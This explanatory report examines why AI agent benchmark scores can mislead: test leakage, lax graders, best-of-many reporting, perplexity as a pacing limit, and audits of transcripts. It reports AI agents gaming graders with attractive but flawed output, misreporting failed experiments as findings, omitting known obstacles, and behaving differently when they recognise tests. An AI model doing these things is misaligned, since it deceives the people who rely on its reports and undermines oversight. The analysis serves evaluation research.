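A valid score can stop being valid once developers have a reason to raise it. They can raise it in several ways without improving the agent, and none of these necessarily widens its uncertainty interval.

A score can be precise and still mislead if the agent has trained on the test tasks. Suppose an agent solves 60% of a suite's 100 tasks, then 20 tasks of average difficulty leak and it learns to pass all of them. Its score rises to 68%, though it still solves only 60% of the rest. The run-to-run margin of error also narrows, because the agent now passes the leaked tasks every time. Leaks are hard to prove from outside. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra's record on TasteVal, a benchmark of research taste, may involve some leakage, but this is only a suspicion.

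An agent can exploit a grader that doesn't inspect its work closely. In an architecture project for the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a building, but its 3D model of the building was flawed. A grader had to open the 3D model and inspect the geometry to notice. Using professional software this way is among current agents' weakest skills, so an AI judge tends to miss the same faults that an AI worker makes. In Epoch AI's November test, AI models also preferred their own output to better human work.

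If a developer tries ten equally good set-ups and publishes the best result, the published score is on average 1.5 standard errors too high. That is about 2.4 points if the run-to-run noise is similar to that on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard. Readers can't detect this bias from the interval around the winning run, because it looks like any other run's interval.

Set-ups can also differ between competitors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points, at about 5% of the cost, on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional assignments. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which a fallback model took over. The excluded tasks can't plausibly explain the lead, since Fable would have needed to score about 75 points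 higher on them than on the rest to close the gap.

The cost comparison is weaker because OpenAI ran Astra one step below its maximum reasoning setting but Fable at its maximum, where Fable is most expensive. Astra seems much cheaper on most of the benchmarks OpenAI published, but the factor of 20 depends on the settings.

### Would perplexity make a good speed limit?

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies pace their progress by adopting common limits based on *perplexity* and other measurements. The companies would promise not to cross each limit until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough.

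Language models learn first by predicting the next token in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. If a model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually comes next, its loss over *N* tokens is

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ,

and its perplexity is e^*L*. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Lower is better.

This is a very reliable measure, because a test text can contain millions of tokens. But Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. (He is Anthropic's chief science officer, not the Kaplan who studied drift in chat models.) IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, gives his comparison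 of OpenAI's models, using Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost identical losses, even though their index scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

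Kaplan also argues that developers could manipulate loss more easily than other measures once it became a limit. Under a limit, unlike on a leaderboard, a developer gains by looking less capable. It could, for example, leave out of pretraining the kind of text on which others measure the loss, then teach the missing skills later. Even without deception, a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where Kaplan worries that flawed training tasks can directly teach models to chase scores.

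In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among reasoning models with public weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the capability of the best models (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, such a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result transfers directly, since companies under a limit would put more effort into the other stages.

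Perplexity can also mislead when comparing models from different companies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that models split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model divides a passage into 250 tokens with a loss of 2.0 each, and another divides it into 200 tokens with a loss of 2.5 each. Both have a total loss of 500, so they predict the passage equally well, but their perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters removes this difference. The choice of test text still matters, and OpenAI admits that it has little text it kept out of training.

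These objections are strong against using perplexity as the only limit, but weaker against Pachocki's actual proposal, which includes other measurements. Mowshowitz also considers perplexity useful despite its faults. Kaplan would instead combine capability benchmarks such as Epoch AI's index with direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, data on how much AI speeds up research, external auditors working inside the companies, and a delay before a new model helps build its successor. That seems better than any single number, though the index also misses some things, as the 17-point gap suggests.

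### Held-out tasks, transcripts and outside outcomes

Evaluators usually guard against training on the test by using tasks that no developer has seen. They can keep tasks private, as METR does with most of its suite, or use material newer than the model. Epoch AI tested GPT-6 Astra on the video game *Slay the Spire*, which people have written about online for nearly a decade, and on its sequel, released in 2026. At the hardest difficulty, Astra won 17% of runs of the original and 35% of runs of the sequel. The sequel is easier at that setting, where top human players win about 95% of runs, compared with about 85% in the original. Even so, there is no sign in these results that Astra depended on what it had read about the original.

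Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, applied a similar idea to research. They asked agents to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent paper that was not in the models' training data. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This is an early result based on one technique, and the test will stop being fair once newer models have been trained on the paper containing that technique.

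An evaluator who uses held-out tasks can still miss serious leaks. In the example where leaks raise a score from 60% to 68%, suppose the evaluator compares the public suite with 100 new private tasks. The margin for comparing two different sets of 100 tasks was about nine points in the earlier example, so the evaluator would usually miss an eight-point inflation. Private tasks wouldn't help the support firm either, because it would still be counting closed conversations.

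Reading transcripts can reveal faults that a score doesn't show. In Epoch AI's October test, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. Its report would have passed an automatic check that the report existed and had a clear conclusion.

Audits need a fairly large sample to find rare problems. If an agent cheats on 1% of attempts, reading 100 random transcripts has a 63% chance of including at least one case, and reading 300 has a 95% chance. The reader must also recognise the cheating. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than its predecessor to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. An agent that recognises tests may behave better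 in them than in use. Kaplan raises this problem for Anthropic's automated scores for misaligned behaviour, which fell from 3.19 for the small model Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The fall could mean that larger models behave better or that they are better at noticing the test.

Outcomes outside the evaluation, such as the support tickets in the interview study, are the most direct check on validity, but they take longer to observe and have causes other than the agent. OpenAI's data on its own research are a good example of such outcomes. Agents' estimated success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled to 46% between March and October. Success rates differed by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models.

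People disagree about what these figures imply for benchmarks. Naam uses them to argue that METR-style horizons are far too long for real work. The figures support that claim better than they support a claim that the upward trend isn't real, because the doubling suggests that agents were improving quickly, as the benchmarks indicated.

Even the trend can mislead, because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. If half of the tasks were monitoring and half were serving code, the overall success rate would be 52%. If monitoring grew to 70% of the tasks, the rate would rise to 63% with no change in the agents. The rate could also fall with no change in the agents, since researchers who come to trust an agent may give it harder work. OpenAI could remove part of this effect by weighting October's success rate for each type of task by that type's share of the tasks in March. This would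 not correct for changes in difficulty within each type.
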